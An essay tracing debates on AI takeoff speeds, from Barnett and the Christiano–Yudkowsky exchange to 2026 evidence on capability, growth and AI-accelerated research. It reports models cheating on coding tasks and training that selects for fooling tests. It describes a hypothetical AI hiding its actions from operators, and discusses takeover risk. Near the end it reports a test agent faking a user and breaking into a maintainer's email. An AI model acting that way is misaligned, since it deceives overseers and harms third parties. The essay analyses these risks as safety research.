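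Sammy Martin also expected a continuous takeoff, but he thought a badly managed one would still be extremely dangerous, and that it could be too late to deal with many problems in the year they arose. In a later comment, he imagined the whole field adopting one alignment method that turns out to have a deep flaw. Failures appear and get rapidly worse over a couple of years. People may understand what is happening, but nobody has done the research for a different method, and there isn't time to start.

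Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, develops Barnett's second response into a plan for early AGI. Developers run many largely independent tests on a model during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale with Claude 3.7, when it found partially trained versions cheating on coding tasks and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

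The plan has the weakness the commenter feared, because every time developers retrain a model until it passes, they select a little for models that can fool the tests. Anthropic thought it plausible that developers could repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if they had excellent versions of all its proposed tests, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of attempts might be too many. It also expected the approach to start failing once AIs are substantially better than humans at reasoning.

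Continuity may help here, because each generation of AI could help align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, though its two authors don't fully accept the case they set out. This works only if the helper is trustworthy and someone can judge its work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that people could still understand what models at the time were doing by reviewing it directly, so nobody had yet had to oversee systems smarter than themselves.

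### When the leader keeps its AI to itself

Barnett's claims about power and safety are hard to reconcile. He says one company might pull far ahead, and also that no AI will be stronger than all earlier projects combined. Both can be true if the company improves its AI in small steps, but then the company may hold most of the strength of those earlier projects.

Suppose a company's AI doubles in capability every month, with a new version every week, and suppose that capabilities add up. The company's earlier versions together are then nearly six times as capable as its newest one. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, all its versions together are only about a tenth as capable as the company's newest version. Addition probably overstates the older systems' combined capability, since a group of weak chess players can't play as well as a grandmaster.

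So if the newest AI defects, the company might be able to stop it with earlier versions, but the rest of the world probably couldn't. Those earlier versions come from the same developers and much the same training, so they may well share its faults. Outsiders would also see a jump if the company released its AI after months of secrecy, as they may have with AlphaGo. Flo's complaint that the definition was too broad applies here too.

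A lead can also make repairs easier, because a company that is six months ahead can pause to fix a fault without being overtaken. If doublings speed up to one a month and rivals learn enough to hold the company's advantage at 1.4 times, its lead shrinks to two weeks. Power is then more evenly spread, but the company has only two weeks to find and fix the fault before a rival has an equally capable AI, possibly with the same fault. Anthropic accepted that alignment might prove enormously slow and expensive, in which case its plan would work only if competition and regulation allowed developers to take as long as they needed.

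## 2021 to 2026: Christiano against Yudkowsky, and how AI progress has gone

In September 2021 Yudkowsky read Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* and typed out his objections as he went. Christiano then joined the chat, and they argued until after midnight. They published the log that year, and it covers many of the points that Barnett had tried to clarify in 2019.

### Smooth by what measure?

Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, without ever having a year of 3,000% growth. He thought world output tends to return to its trend whatever happens, partly because regulation holds it there. If scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but must wait years for permission to sell it, an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He thought an AI would noticeably raise growth only once it was strong enough to get around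 the institutions in its way, and by then it could also kill everyone.

Yudkowsky didn't deny that weaker systems would come first. He said that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. A pile's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the last. Over 10,000 generations, a chain reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if the factor is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. So a 0.2% change in the factor, however gradual, can turn a heap of uranium in which chain reactions die out into a working reactor. He concluded that people can always find some step that was continuous at some level, and that they can still experience discontinuous effects.

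*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is constant, but nobody knows beforehand that IQ is the quantity to plot.

Christiano questioned why there would be a sudden jump. He argued that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first. He expected capability to be doubling about once a year when AI overtook human researchers, because that is roughly the pace humans manage. Later AI would double the speed of the whole field, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after another three.

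This adds a hyperbolic schedule to Barnett's claim that self-improvement can be continuous. Like Barnett, Christiano also distinguished continuity from speed. But Barnett's definition doesn't specify which quantity should follow its past trend, and Christiano and Yudkowsky made no progress on that question. When Christiano proposed measuring the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of output for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought these would be nice to know but might have no bearing on anything important.

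The exchange also left Barnett's hope about early failures unsettled. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would do nothing because it would expect to be caught, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything would act. In this example, behaviour changes abruptly even though the ability to conceal rises smoothly. An earlier, simpler AI might have learned to avoid whatever its operators disliked, and Yudkowsky expected the operators to be pleased with it.

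Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about AI spending. Christiano put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions eventually. He thought nobody could outspend an industry that large the way DeepMind had outspent everyone else at Go. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

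### Whose predictions were better?

Christiano mainly complained that Yudkowsky kept describing events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 as defeats for people like Christiano, though Yudkowsky hadn't said beforehand what he expected. Christiano thought the predictions he could draw from Yudkowsky's view for 2015 to 2020 were more wrong than right, and that the view did badly on everyday events generally. He offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky answered that they would both forecast the next few years by extending straight lines, because he expected business as usual until the world started to end.

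Codex, then OpenAI's new coding assistant, shows the difficulty. Christiano guessed that it would ramp up to being worth under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. There are no good figures for Codex alone, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) gives the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. On a logarithmic chart this is a nearly straight line, as Christiano expected, though far steeper than a yearly doubling. Some of the acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about 10-fold a year, became a larger part of the total.

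They did find one event to disagree about. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano started below 4% and settled on 8%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but 16% against 8% favours him by only two to one, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

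Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were closer than the tone of their debate suggests. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In 2022 he wrote that most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition. He thought this transition was more likely to take years than decades, with a real chance of months, and that this speed made alignment harder.

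### The quarrel over "slow"

In 2024 the LessWrong writer Raemon argued that "slow" was a misleading name for the kind of takeoff Christiano expected, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had long assumed that the word referred to calendar time. If anything, Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be quicker, because people would be using AI to improve AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff they would start doing so seriously only near the end. Raemon also argued that policymakers who heard "slow" would conclude that they had plenty of time, and preferred the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

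The AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen later objected to the whole idea of takeoff speeds. He called Christiano's four-year test arbitrary and saw no reason to group together the worlds that pass it. He also thought the terms carry unstated assumptions, for example that in a slow takeoff people will have recognized the danger, or that alignment will be much easier. He preferred to ask how far apart people expect two milestones to be, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research. One person replied that the names were bad but defended the underlying question of whether takeoff will be smooth or sharp, which had divided AI safety researchers for about ten years. They argued that replacing it with a list of dates would let people compare forecasts without giving them the reasons behind those forecasts.

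Larsen's complaint seems right about how people use the words, and Barnett's term has the same problem, because "continuous" sounds like "manageable". Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests instead measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' thinking. She suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but aren't worried about it assume this number will stay small.

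The opposite assumption, that a catastrophe needs a discontinuity, has also caused trouble. One critic of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for expecting doom identified 13 points that depended heavily on a discontinuity, and thought continuity made those disasters less likely but introduced different ones. The argument returned in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier, reviewing it for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its case relied on a sudden jump in capability that the book did little to defend. Max Harms, a researcher at Soares's institute, replied that the case didn't need a sudden jump, because however gradually AI improves, there is a first time when it is strong enough to win, and whatever people learned from weaker systems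 has to work then.

Harms's reply is logically sound, and Barnett's 2019 post gives no reason to reject it. But continuity still affects the odds. If the last safe system is almost as capable as the first dangerous one, testing the safe system should reveal more about the dangerous one, unless a small gain in ability changes which actions best serve the AI's goals, as in Yudkowsky's example.

Writing in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Barnett and Ege Erdil argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from automating research. They reasoned that an AI able to do a researcher's entire job would need skills useful in many other jobs, so broad automation should be well under way by then. In 2019 Barnett had made no claim about which work AI would take over first. In 2025 he also co-founded Mechanize,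 a company that aims to automate all work, so he had a stake in the answer.

### Capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is probably the closest match to the vertical axis that Yudkowsky asked for. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend and five points above the previous record. In Grace's terms, those five points equal about four months of progress at the earlier rate, far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for in chess. About a week later Epoch found that OpenAI's newest model roughly matched that score, so no single project had pulled far ahead either, at least among publicly available models.

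AI progress has so far been continuous by Barnett's definition, but it still surprised people. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks figures he published in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and finds that he underestimated the pace. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worse than AI experts, and only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic.

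An index built from benchmarks may also rise faster than useful ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against internal figures from two companies. At an 80% success rate, the length implied by the Epoch index was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times what Google measured. Some of that gap must come from real work being messier than test questions. The gap is a reason not to read 14 points a year as a steady rise in what AI can do for an employer.

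### Output

World output hasn't grown in step with AI capability. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, partly because most of the money is spent on imports. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires growth of about 19% a year for four years. In 2021 he also thought it very likely that the world would see a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe, and there hasn't been such a year yet.

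Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article on AI and the economic future, explains the lag with weak links. Many tasks depend on one another, so the ones people still do hold back the rest. If a job consists of two equally long tasks and AI does one instantly, output per worker doubles but rises no further until somebody automates the other. Jones thinks growth might exceed 5% a year once AI has taken over nearly all the weak links, which could take decades. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening but still expect growth of only 4 to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years. At 5%, an economy doubles in about 14 years.

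Kokotajlo, who had argued over decisive strategic advantage in 2019, drew a different lesson from the lag. In his view, an AI could take control before it was deployed throughout the economy, because it only has to neutralise its opponents, and that may take less time. His precedent is similar to Barnett's example of rifles. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on much the same path as in antiquity, and growth didn't pick up properly until around 1850.

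This is why he expects a "fast" takeoff by Christiano's definition. He thinks superintelligence is a few years away and that output will double within a year once it exists, which leaves too little time for weaker systems to double output first. If the world economy grows at 3% a year until then, it will have grown by about 13% over the preceding four years, whereas a slow takeoff requires 100%. Capability could still rise smoothly throughout. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies would develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies. Since 2021 the evidence has favored Kokotajlo's view of the order of events, though a few more years of rapid deployment could change that.

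### AI research

If output lags, the earliest sign of a takeoff may appear inside the AI companies. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code.

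These two reports are compatible, because Anthropic measured the share of the work done by AI, while DeepMind measured how fast the research progressed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The rating also came from Anthropic's own models.

Better evidence on pace came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. According to Lorica's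 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's tentative view was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Capability depends on algorithms and computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff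 informally report.

Doubling a company's rate of progress puts it one year ahead of its old trend after one year, but without a jump, because no new model is far better than the last. Whether this fits Barnett's definition depends on whether one extrapolates the level of capability or its growth. The doubling looks much more like the first step of Christiano's 2021 schedule, though he was talking about the entire field moving twice as fast, and the 1.4 figure suggests that the field isn't there yet.

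Future progress depends on whether the feedback loop strengthens. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling without a bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views about computing power, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. The findings are some evidence against the order that Barnett and Erdil expected, since AI is speeding up research while its effect on the wider economy is still small. They could reasonably reply that AI is a long way from doing a researcher's whole job.

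### Christiano's warning

None of this has reassured Christiano. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military.

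A few days later, in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that time closer to 10% than 1%. He had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself. If superintelligence did arrive that soon and output doubled within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition.

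Barnett had predicted that some AI would misbehave and fail before any succeeded, and Christiano's example from Toronto fits. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer obstructed it, Field reports, the agent invented another user to vouch for the request and broke into the maintainer's email. People do get warnings, then, but Christiano doubts that they can use them in time. He thinks companies' methods for judging risk are probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly, and that a company which built a very powerful AI and held it back could well have it stolen. He wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect them, because otherwise they may be unable to slow down after seeing their models go badly wrong.
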